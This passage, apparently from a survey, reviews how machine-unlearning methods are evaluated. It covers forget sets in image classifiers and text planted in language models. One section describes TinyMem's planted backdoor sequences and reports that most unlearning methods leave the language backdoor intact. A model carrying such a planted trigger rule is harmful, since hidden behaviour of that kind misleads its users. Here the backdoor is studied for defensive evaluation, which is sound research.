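GA+ runs gradient ascent on the forget set, then trains further on the retain set. An evaluator using a random forget set would have missed most of GA+'s leakage. A forget set of only vulnerable pictures would have been no better, because the attack succeeded only when GA+ unlearned vulnerable and protected pictures together.

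Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging is responsible. Methods such as GA+ process the forget set in small batches and update the weights in the average direction for each batch. If most of a batch needs little change, the update may be too small for the vulnerable pictures in it. Tuning could add to the problem, because the researchers chose each method's settings partly to match the retrained network's accuracy on the forget set. When that set mixes protected and vulnerable pictures, a method can match the average accuracy by forgetting the protected ones too much and the vulnerable ones too little.

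The forget set in *Learn to Forget* contained only planted pictures. This resembles the "vulnerable only" column, so the results may make unlearning look easier than it would be if the hospital letter were one of many deletion requests. An experimenter could easily correct this by adding some ordinary training pictures to the forget set and still scoring only the planted ones.

Naderloui and colleagues also ran a test closer to normal use, with 600 vulnerable and 600 random pictures. Of the vulnerable pictures, they left 100 in the training set to guard against the privacy onion effect, unlearned 250 and held out 250. After GA+, RULI again identified at least 20% of the unlearned canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaged over the unlearning methods, its identification rate was about 12 times that of a population attack on CIFAR-10 and about nine times on CIFAR-100.

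These rates are imprecise. With 250 held-out pictures, a false-alarm rate of 1% allows only two mistakes, so one or two unusual pictures can change the result noticeably. The figures in the table above also come from a single run of each method.

In a separate comparison, averaged over ten runs, most of the improvement in identifying pictures came from a harder forget set rather than a better attack. For SCRUB, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of random pictures from one class. Switching to RULI's attack raised this to only 1.7%, while keeping U-LiRA and switching to vulnerable pictures in a mixture raised it to 8.6%. Changing both raised it to 11.8%.

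Mixing helps less consistently than using vulnerable pictures does. In a transformer fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, the attack on SCRUB identified 6.0% of random pictures, 11.7% of vulnerable pictures unlearned on their own and 10.9% of vulnerable pictures used as canaries. For ℓ1-sparse, the corresponding figures were 0.8%, 2.4% and 6.3%.

RULI also found that unlearning lowered accuracy on vulnerable pictures in the retain set. A retrained CIFAR-10 network labelled 96% of these pictures correctly, but the unlearned networks labelled only 45% to 81% correctly. Their accuracy on the whole retain set was still between 94% and 98%, because vulnerable pictures are a small part of it. Experiments with planted data could also report accuracy on vulnerable retained pictures, since the retain set contains naturally memorised pictures whether or not the forget set does.

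The framework still needs a lot of computation. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models, as well as the networks needed to find vulnerable pictures. They estimate that evaluating 1,200 targets takes as much computation as training 36 single shadow models, compared with 270 for their own implementation of U-LiRA.

### Mislabelled pictures and the interclass confusion test

Mislabelled pictures are the forget sets most similar to STL-10 birds planted as "trucks". The experimenter gives some of the benchmark's own pictures wrong labels, trains the network on them and then tries to make it unlearn them. A network retrained without these pictures should usually label them correctly, so the experimenter knows how successful unlearning should change the predictions, unlike with planted skirts.

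Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, designed the interclass confusion test around this idea. Instead of scattering wrong labels across the dataset, they swap labels between two similar classes. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the test works like this:

1. Start with a training set that has 4,000 cats and 4,000 dogs, as well as the other eight classes.
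2. Relabel 2,000 of the cats as "dog" and 2,000 of the dogs as "cat".
3. Train a network on the whole dataset, including the wrong labels.
4. Unlearn the 4,000 mislabelled pictures.
5. Count how often the network still confuses cats and dogs, both on the forgotten pictures and on test pictures.

The training data now contains as many cats labelled "dog" as cats labelled "cat". The network can memorise each picture's label, but the labels give it no general rule for telling the animals apart, so it should do badly on new cats and dogs. A network retrained without the mislabelled pictures should do much better, because it has 2,000 correctly labelled examples of each animal.

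Goel and colleagues measure the confusion with a targeted error, which ignores mistakes that involve any other class:

targeted error = (cats labelled "dog" + dogs labelled "cat") / (all cats + all dogs)

Suppose the test set has 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs. If the original network labels 420 cats "dog" and 380 dogs "cat", its targeted error is 800/2,000, or 40%. If a retrained network makes 130 and 110 of these mistakes, its error is 12%. An unlearned network with an error of 25% has then removed a little over half of the extra confusion. (These counts are invented to illustrate the formula.)

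The targeted error on the forgotten pictures shows whether the network retains the wrong labels. On test pictures, it shows whether those labels still affect how the network classifies animals that weren't in its training data. Membership inference can't measure this wider effect.

Goel and colleagues checked how well the test detects incomplete unlearning by making networks that were incomplete by design. They took a 110-layer network, retrained only its last few layers on the retain set and left the earlier layers as they were. The more layers they retrained, the less information about the forget set should remain. They compared interclass confusion with three other kinds of forget set:

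| Forget set | Result on forgotten pictures | Result on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random correctly labelled pictures | Barely distinguished one retrained layer from ten | No clear trend |
| A whole class | Looked complete after one retrained layer | Looked complete after one retrained layer |
| Random pictures with random wrong labels | Detected remaining information by error, but not by membership inference | No clear trend |
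| Cats and dogs with swapped labels | Detected remaining information | Detected remaining information |

Retraining only the last layer thus passes the whole-class test but leaves much of the confusion in place, which fits the evidence from linear probes.

Random wrong labels affect how the network classifies the mislabelled pictures but have little systematic effect on others. The network confuses new cats and dogs only when many labels are wrong in the same way. Fifty planted STL-10 birds labelled "truck" are all wrong in the same way, but genuine birds far outnumber them, so their effect on new birds is probably too small to measure. Goel and colleagues report that their test needs about 1% of the dataset to detect memorised labels reliably and about 5% to detect the effect on new pictures. The planted pictures in *Learn to Forget* probably made up just under 1% of the dataset.

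The test also shows why an unlearning method may need the retain set. Besides losing what it learned from the mislabelled pictures, the network must learn the difference between cats and dogs, which the conflicting labels had obscured. A method that uses only the forget set has no correctly labelled cats to learn from. It could reverse the wrong labels in this two-class example, but only with the information that they were swapped.

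The starting network also affects how well unlearning works. Goel and colleagues reduced memorisation of the wrong labels by stopping training early and using CutMix, which combines parts of different training pictures. This barely changed the confusion on unseen pictures before unlearning, but it made the confusion easier to remove. With both measures, retraining 10 layers worked almost as well as retraining 50 layers of a normally trained network. Comparisons between unlearning methods should therefore start from the same original network.

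A low targeted error does not prove that unlearning succeeded. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a targeted error of only 10%, because most of its mistakes involve other classes, so the evaluator must also check accuracy on the other eight classes. There is also no agreed passing score, since even a perfectly retrained network confuses some cats and dogs. The retrained network's error is the natural reference, as it was for the forgetting rate.

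*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, the 2023 paper that introduced SCRUB, used a small version of the test. The researchers trained on 100 pictures from each of five CIFAR-10 classes, after swapping the labels of 50 pictures in each of two classes. On 200 test pictures from those two classes, the original ResNet confused the classes 92 times on average, the retrained network 18 times and SCRUB 20 times. Further training on the retain set left 79 mistakes. With another kind of network, SCRUB made 18 mistakes and the retrained network 11. SCRUB was clearly the best method in that comparison, but three runs with so few pictures aren't enough to establish that it matches retraining.

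### Corruption that is only partly identified

So far, the unlearning method has received every picture whose influence it should remove, but a company that discovers bad labels in its data may have found only some of them. Researchers call this problem corrective unlearning. If the company knows of 300 out of 1,000 corrupted pictures, the other 700 remain in the retain set, and retraining teaches the network their wrong labels again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore notes that ordinary retraining is not the gold standard for this problem. The right reference is a network trained without any of the 1,000, and only someone who knows which pictures those are, such as an experimenter who corrupted them, can train it.

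Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, organise these problems along two axes. The discovery rate is the share of the corrupted data that someone has identified, 30% in this example. Regularity is how much the corrupted examples have in common. They tested three levels of regularity:

- Low: random pictures with random wrong labels.
- Medium: pictures from two classes with their labels swapped, as in the interclass confusion test.
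- High: pictures that share an added visual pattern and the same wrong label, as in some deliberate attacks on training data.

The undiscovered pictures do more harm when their errors follow a rule. If 700 randomly mislabelled pictures remain, the network may memorise the wrong labels, but this should have little effect on how it labels other pictures. If the 700 pictures instead share an added pattern, the network can easily relearn the rule and apply it to any picture with that pattern, including the 300 that the company removed.

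Because retraining is no longer a reliable reference, Schoepf and colleagues measure two accuracies directly. "Healed" is the share of corrupted training images that the network labels correctly, and "utility" is its accuracy on clean test images. They multiply the two, so a network that heals 80% of the corrupted images and has 90% test accuracy scores 72%.

Existing methods tended to work in only part of this space. Potion, which looks for the few weights most responsible for the forget set, did well on highly regular corruption but badly damaged the network when the wrong labels were random. Example-tied dropout reserves some neurons for memorising individual examples during training and switches them off afterwards. This removes the effect of many isolated wrong labels, but it works poorly on a shared pattern, because the network learns that in its general-purpose neurons, which stay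 on.

REM tries to cover the whole space by moving the corruption into a part of the network that it can discard:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Raise the error of the original neurons on the known corrupted pictures, without using the retain set.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to repair its accuracy. Each ordinary picture uses its own random selection of the new neurons, while all known corrupted pictures share one selection. The shared neurons should learn the corruption, and undiscovered corrupted pictures may partly use them too.
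4. Discard the new neurons.

Averaged over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, REM scored 73.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.5% for retraining and 31.7% for no unlearning. The separate results, for a network of half the usual size with 1,000 corrupted pictures, are less even:

| Corruption | No unlearning | REM, 10% identified | REM, all identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 45.0% | 58.0% | 77.2% |
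| Labels swapped between two classes | 36.8% | 41.4% | 74.3% |
| Shared pattern and label | 13.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Knowing 100 examples worked as well as knowing 1,000 when the examples shared a pattern, but helped very little when classes were swapped. Schoepf and colleagues describe REM as performing strongly across the whole space. That is fair compared with earlier methods, but confusion between classes is still largely unsolved when only some of the affected examples are known.

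Planted OOD data occupies a small part of this space. *Learn to Forget* probably gave the unlearning method every planted picture in its default experiment, which makes the discovery rate 100%. The regularity of planted data depends on its labels. STL-10 pictures that were each given a random label would have low regularity. Fifty skirts labelled "bird" have fairly high regularity, since they look alike and nothing in CIFAR-10 contradicts their label. Fifty STL-10 birds labelled "truck" are closer to the swapped classes, because thousands of correctly labelled birds contradict that label.

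This placement is a judgement, but an experimenter could test it. Schoepf and colleagues recommend a consistency score, which measures how often networks give a corrupted example its corrupted label after training on other corrupted examples but not that one. A high score for the skirts would show that the network had learned a rule about skirts instead of memorising fifty separate pictures.

An experimenter could also use planted pictures to test lower discovery rates by giving the unlearning method only some of them, though this would test removal of a whole rule rather than of particular pictures. "Healed" would have no meaning for skirts, so the experimenter would have to compare the network with one trained without skirts.

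Some corrective methods do not use the original training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) assumes that the training set is no longer available and that the user has only a substitute set of examples with the same kind of corruption. This approach suits systematic errors much better than a single memorised photo, because no other example would contain the specific information to be removed.

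### Choosing a forget set

The options suit different questions about an unlearning method:

| Forget set | What the retrained network does | What the test can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted OOD pictures | Rarely gives them their planted labels, unless they resemble the task | Incomplete removal, with a known cause and few training runs | Often has few related pictures in the retain set, so it can hide damage |
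| Random real pictures | Labels most of them correctly | Needless damage in a typical deletion request | Little to remove, so doing nothing can score well |
| Most memorised real pictures | Gets many of them wrong | Incomplete removal of real data | Finding them takes many networks or a substitute measure |
| Vulnerable pictures among others (RULI) | Treats them as unseen | Leakage that averages hide, and differences from retraining | Needs many shadow models |
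| Random wrong labels | Usually gives the correct labels | Memory of individual wrong labels | Little measurable effect on unseen pictures |
| Labels swapped between two classes | Tells most of the two classes apart | Memory of wrong labels and damage to unseen pictures | No agreed passing score, and the corruption is unusually heavy |
| Partly identified corruption | Learns the undiscovered corruption again | Whether a method can generalise from known examples | Does not test the removal of particular examples alone |

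## Planted text in language models

Planting is still common in research on language models, because experimenters can easily write text that no model has trained on. The design has improved since *The Secret Sharer* and *Learn to Forget*. Recent experiments keep matched texts out of training as a control and vary how often a model trains on each planted text. One also restricts which weights can store the text.

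### Early examples

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, planted a telephone number in the text of "Alice in Wonderland" and then removed it from a language model trained on that text. Their method estimates how the model's weights would differ if the text had contained something else in place of the number, then changes the weights by that amount. The method suits cases where a number has leaked into many emails, because deleting every affected email would also remove useful text.

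TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, uses biographies of invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, any information a model has about them must come from the biographies. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses the same kind of control to test unlearning metrics. It provides more than 450 models for which the correct result is known, so researchers can check whether a metric produces that result.

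TOFU adds its biographies during fine-tuning, a short round of training after the main one (pretraining). But much of the text people might want removed enters a model during pretraining. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained and fine-tuned models respond differently to unlearning.

### Random insertion in Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2026) planted text during pretraining. They trained models in pairs, with a "standard" model trained on ordinary web text and a "perturbed" model trained on the same text plus planted material. The models in the four main pairs have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

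The planted material imitates the kinds of text that commonly prompt complaints. For copyright, it includes passages from Wikipedia and from popular and unpopular books. For privacy, it includes court cases, chats and artificial biographies with details such as a birthplace and an email address. It also includes questions from standard benchmarks, because a model that has memorised them can appear more capable than it is.

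Wei and colleagues inserted the material as follows:

1. Remove any web document that matches a planted text, so that the number of copies is known. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.
2. Assign each planted text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Smaller collections use only some of these counts.
3. For each copy, choose a random training sequence and insert the text between two of its documents.
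4. Trim the sequence to its original length without cutting the planted text.

Together, the copies make up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models, whereas the networks in *Learn to Forget* were less accurate with planted data. Wei and colleagues also trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one kind of planted text. These behaved like the model trained on all the kinds, so the different kinds seem to interfere little with each other.

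### Matched members and non-members

The texts that appear zero times are the control that *Learn to Forget* lacked. The training texts were chosen at random, so members and non-members should not differ systematically in style, difficulty or subject. Unfamiliarity could make the oracle wrong about STL-10 pictures, but it cannot explain a difference between these two groups because the selection was random.

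An earlier benchmark, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as members of the training set and later ones as non-members, so an attack could succeed just by detecting references to recent events.

The standard models make it possible to check the matching. They trained on none of the planted texts, so a membership attack should do no better than chance on them. The table gives the AUC of an attack that uses only the model's error on each text, for the models with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Chance is 0.5:

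| Copies | Book passages, perturbed | Book passages, standard | Biographies, perturbed | Biographies, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.538 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 | 0.652 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.897 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

With all copy counts combined, the standard model's AUC was 0.507 for passages and 0.499 for biographies, so the groups are well matched. The deviations at 64 and 256 copies are larger, probably because there were few texts at those counts.

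In the top row, the AUC for passages that appeared once is 0.539, only slightly above the 0.522 for the standard model, which did not train on them. The attack therefore found very little trace of these passages. A more sensitive attack might find more, but a hospital letter that appeared once in the training data could be a weak test of unlearning in a model like this, even though it is clearly out of place.

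Random assignment does not help if the planted texts overlap. Many questions in ELLie, one of the planted benchmarks, share their first sentence, and some that never appeared in the training data had the same first sentence as questions that appeared repeatedly. The perturbed models answered more than half of the supposedly unseen questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how the amount of training text affects memorisation.

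The biographies have a milder version of this problem because they share a template. Wei and colleagues found that the perturbed models assigned higher probabilities than the standard models did, even to biographies that neither had trained on. As with the planted skirts, a comparison with held-back examples therefore shows only what a model retained about individual biographies. Measuring what it learned about the template requires a comparison with the standard model.

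### The unlearning experiment

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on their largest perturbed model, using passages from unpopular books and the artificial biographies. They divided each collection into three sets:

- Unlearn: half of the texts that appeared 256 times, which the method has to remove.
- Keep: the other half of those texts, which the model should still remember.
- Unseen: the texts that appeared zero times.

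They scored each passage by the average log-probability the model gave its tokens. For biographies, they gave the model the text up to a personal detail and measured how often it ranked the correct continuation above the alternatives. A successful unlearning method would make the model match the standard model on the Unlearn set without changing its results on the other two sets.

The comparison covered three unlearning methods. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget set. RR (Representation Rerouting) redirects those representations away from their original values. SatImp (Saturation-Importance) raises the error on the forget set, weighting some tokens more than others. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles used to represent general knowledge.

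None of the three methods reached the target with any of the settings tried. All three made the model forget the Unlearn set, but they also worsened its results on the Keep and Unseen sets. SatImp came closest, and it did better than RMU even though the search covered at most 18 combinations of settings for SatImp and 54 for RMU. Using the Keep set as the retain set did not solve the problem, even though the methods then trained directly on the texts they were supposed to preserve.

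This is a harder test than removing skirts from CIFAR-10, because the Keep set contains examples that closely resemble those in the forget set. The result is also consistent with the translation experiment by Baluta and colleagues, in which unlearning ordinary sentences did more damage than unlearning random strings.

The target for the Unlearn set is slightly too strict. The standard model has not learned the biographies' template, so matching it would remove too much. A model retrained without only the Unlearn biographies would still learn the template from the others, so it should score about the same on the Unlearn set as on the Unseen set. Because the biographies were assigned at random, the perturbed model's average score on the Unseen set is a good estimate of the retrained model's score on the Unlearn set, and using it avoids another pretraining run. The methods' damage to the Keep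 set would still be a failure under either target.

Every text in the Unlearn set had also appeared 256 times, so the experiment tests removal of strongly memorised text. A method might do less damage when removing text that is less strongly memorised.

### Planted text that fades

A model can also lose planted text without any unlearning. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the planted text only during one half or one quarter of training.

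When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of it. For Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies, memorisation rose as the copies appeared, peaked once the model had trained on all of them, and then declined. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of it than when it was spread over the whole run. Models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to memorise a text than models trained on 100 billion.

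The difficulty of an unlearning test depends on when the experimenter plants the text, because later training can weaken the model's memory of it. Benchmarks that add the text during fine-tuning plant it at the end of training, so it has no time to fade before the test. Fading can also make an unlearning method look better than it is, because many methods include further training on the retain set, which might weaken the planted text on its own. A fair comparison would include a copy of the original model with the same amount of further training and no attempt to unlearn.

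A model may retain traces of text that it no longer reproduces. Wei and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds, and the biographies show why. Each biography ends with a long random identifier. After training on many copies, a model could complete the identifier when given the rest of the biography, but not when given only the person's name. A test that used only the name would have suggested that the model had not memorized the identifier.

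### Choosing where the model stores the text

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, test removal inside the model by deciding beforehand which weights can learn the planted information. They worked with two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

1. Take 1,200 invented people and split them into six groups.
2. Assign each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. The input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks of the network are excluded.
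3. Continue pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text, text about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text can change all the weights, but text about a person can change only the weights assigned to that person's group.
4. Teach the model to answer questions by training only its last two blocks, using 150 of the people.
5. From the others, select people whose details the model can recite. Three groups supply the forget set and three the retain set.

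The details are email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each type, there are 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The method needs a fairly large share of the weights, since neither model memorised enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of them.

Because the experimenters know which weights hold the forgotten details, they can check whether unlearning changes those weights more than others. They score each weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed what the model had learned. They compute the AUC, which here is the probability that a random weight assigned to the forget set scores higher than a random weight outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues scored the changes in several ways and reported the best result for each method.

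They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model to give the forgotten answers a low probability, and pushes less hard as that probability falls. If p is the probability of an answer with n tokens, and β is a setting, the strength of the push (with SimNPO's margin setting at zero) is:

strength = 2q / (1 + q), where q = p^(β/n)

The strength falls from 1 when the model is certain of the answer to about 0.02 when q is 0.01, which helps prevent excessive forgetting. AlphaEdit changes selected layers in directions that should not affect other facts. MemFlex looks for parts of the network where the forget and retain sets require different changes, and edits only those parts.

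For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues built OracleGrad, which is told which weights hold the forget set. It uses a simple combination of gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, but changes only those weights. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Recalled" is the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model predicts correctly:

| Method | Forget set recalled, 1B | Retain set recalled, 1B | Localisation AUC, 1B | Forget set recalled, 7B | Retain set recalled, 7B | Localisation AUC, 7B |
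|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.911 |

MemFlex and SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the larger model's answers without concentrating their changes on the weights that had learned them. OracleGrad's high AUC was expected because it could change only those weights. The more useful finding is that this very simple method removed almost all of the targeted information and preserved performance on the retain set when given the right weights to change.

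Recall misses some of the damage that unlearning causes. After MemFlex, the larger model still predicted every token of the retained answers correctly, but the probability it gave those answers had fallen to almost zero. SimNPO kept that probability near 100%, but the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 28.8 points. OracleGrad lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points and kept the retained answers highly probable.

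Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details, which it had also memorised, and prompted it 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten people. The models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, the SimNPO model leaked fewer and the OracleGrad model leaked the fewest. This suggests that changing the right weights makes removal more durable.

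However, the evidence for that link is mixed. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its weight changes were barely targeted. After unlearning with MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. A method may therefore make information hard to recover without changing the weights that first encoded it.

The random placement of the weights also puts some methods at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole components of a network, but LACUNA scatters each group's weights across all of them, so an AUC near 0.5 is almost unavoidable for these methods. Boglioni and colleagues found no better precision when they looked only inside the components the methods edited, but that does not show how well the methods would find information stored in a more orderly way. In preliminary tests, the models memorised about as well when each group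 had whole components instead of scattered weights. A version of the benchmark built that way would test these methods more fairly.

LACUNA is easier than Hubble in one respect, because its forget and retain sets always concern different kinds of detail, such as email addresses for one and licence numbers for the other. LACUNA separates them because some methods did badly when both sets concerned the same kind. In Hubble, the texts to keep are exactly the same kind as the texts to remove. The planted material also makes up about 44% of LACUNA's training mixture, far more than in Hubble.

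### Noise and backdoors in TinyMem

OracleGrad has to be told where the information is. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared methods that have to find it themselves. Their test suite, TinyMem, consists of small models that train quickly on either number sequences or Wikipedia text. They planted two kinds of altered sequence, which they describe as out-of-distribution:

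- Noise: random positions in a sequence change by one. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14.
- Backdoor: after a trigger, every remaining item is the same. With 10 as the trigger, the sequence might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2.

A model has to memorise each noisy sequence separately, but it can learn the backdoor as a single rule. Random wrong labels and a shared visual pattern differ in much the same way in image classifiers. The models took longer to learn the noise.

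Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 methods, including five new ones. Their best, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights the model needs to reproduce the planted sequences but does not need for other sequences, and then sets those weights to zero. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the corrected sequences together with the rest of the training data. "Reproduced" is the share of planted sequences that the model completes exactly. Quality is accuracy for the number models and perplexity for the language models, where lower perplexity means better predictions:

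| Model and planted data | Original: reproduced, quality | BalancedSubnet: reproduced, quality, time | Fine-tuning: reproduced, quality, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, noise | 34.73%, 96.98% | 0.06%, 96.11%, 6 s | 0%, 96.98%, 27 s |
| Numbers, backdoor | 99.50%, 96.97% | 0%, 96.79%, 6 s | 0%, 97.00%, 27 s |
| Language, noise | 13.06%, 56.87 | 0%, 57.18, 93 s | 0%, 51.83, 3,650 s |
| Language, backdoor | 100%, 63.15 | 0%, 71.86, 918 s | 0%, 57.91, 3,761 s |

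Fine-tuning gave better quality in all four cases, but BalancedSubnet was between 4 and 39 times faster. Sakarvadia and colleagues prefer BalancedSubnet because it combines speed with good results. Of the 11 unlearning methods, only BalancedSubnet removed the backdoor from the language model. After unlearning with any of the others, the model still reproduced more than 93% of the planted sequences. But BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by about 14%, so even the best of these methods had difficulty with a rule planted in ordinary text.

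*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reran part of this comparison with similar results. Four of the older unlearning methods removed the noise but again left the language backdoor completely intact. A fifth removed the backdoor but raised perplexity from 58 to 103. An experimenter who planted only noise would have missed these failures.

Fine-tuning on the unaltered training data, without corrected versions of the planted sequences, also removed the noise and the backdoor from the language model. This fits Hubble's finding that memorization of planted text can fade once the text stops appearing in training. But TinyMem counts only exact reproduction, and its main comparison does not include a model retrained without the planted sequences. A result of 0% therefore shows only that the model no longer reproduces the sequences exactly, not that it matches a retrained model.

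### Requests that name a song or a book

In all these experiments, the unlearning method receives a forget set compiled in advance. A music publisher might instead simply ask a company to stop its model from reproducing a certain song. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSlate, a benchmark built around such requests. It contains no planted text and covers 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books.

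The main difficulty is that a song's words rarely appear in only one document. Jha and colleagues searched one collection of training text for "Never Gonna Give You Up". Runs of 25 consecutive words that also occur in the collection cover 56.4% of the lyrics, and the matches come from at least 147 documents. They also found the words in computer code, a news report and a sandwich review. Some text predates the song it matches. A song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so a model could learn those lines without training on the song.

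CleanSlate therefore tests the whole process:

1. Choose 50 works that the model can partly reproduce.
2. Search a large collection of text for passages related to those works, and use the results as the forget set.
3. Apply an unlearning method.
4. Measure how much the model can still reproduce from the 50 works and from other works.

Jha and colleagues measure reproduction by giving the model 100 characters of a work and computing the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. They count a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. They also ask the model factual questions about the works, because a model that no longer reproduces a novel's text should still be able to answer questions about its plot.

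They tried two kinds of search. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with the work. The other looks for exact matches. As a check, they also built a forget set directly from the passages used in the evaluation. The table gives the reduction in extractable passages for the requested works, followed by the reduction for other works, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A good result would be a high first number and a second number near zero:

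| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 10.5%, 18.7% | 98.2%, 83.5% | 32.8%, 35.5% |
| BM25, later training text | 6.8%, 20.1% | 92.9%, 86.5% | 37.4%, 48.2% |
| Exact matches, later training text | 7.9%, 20.6% | 84.5%, 79.0% | 34.8%, 44.3% |
| The evaluation passages themselves | 100.0%, 84.9% | 100.0%, 84.1% | 67.5%, 66.1% |

UNDIAL trains the model to match its own predictions, with the scores of the words to forget lowered. With a forget set from BM25, it suppressed almost all the requested passages, while SimNPO suppressed few. SimNPO's weak results therefore do not mean that the search found nothing useful. But whenever a method removed most of the requested text, it also removed most of the extractable text from works that nobody had asked to remove.

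Using the evaluation passages directly did not solve this, so better searching alone would probably not be enough. Jha and colleagues suggest that the works depend on shared text in the training data. The methods may also have taught the models to avoid exact continuations in general, because every example in the forget set had the same format as the test. UNDIAL's results fit that explanation fairly well. With the evaluation passages as the forget set, the models lost most of their ability to recite other works, but accuracy on the factual questions fell by only 2.6 points and general ability hardly changed.

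A forget set also does not have to come from the training data. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), artificial textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. That work was meant to remove knowledge of the stories, which CleanSlate is meant to preserve. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that an ideal forget set should include paraphrases of the unwanted information, even if they never appeared in the training data. The right forget set therefore depends on what the request is meant to achieve.

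The planted-text designs described here cannot test this search, because the experimenters already know what to remove. Hubble deletes web documents that match the planted text, which makes the number of copies exact but also removes the scattered quotations that make a real song hard to find. A good result on Hubble or LACUNA would show that a method can remove a known set of texts, but not that a company could compile the right set from the name of a song or remove it without affecting other songs.

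Experimenters could reproduce part of this problem by inventing a song, inserting the full lyrics in some documents and quotations or paraphrases in others, and giving the company's search system only the title. They would then know exactly which documents the system missed. Hubble already includes models trained on many paraphrases of each biography, so this kind of planting is practical. A real song also shares phrases with older text, which would be harder to reproduce because the experimenters would have to decide in advance which phrases are shared.
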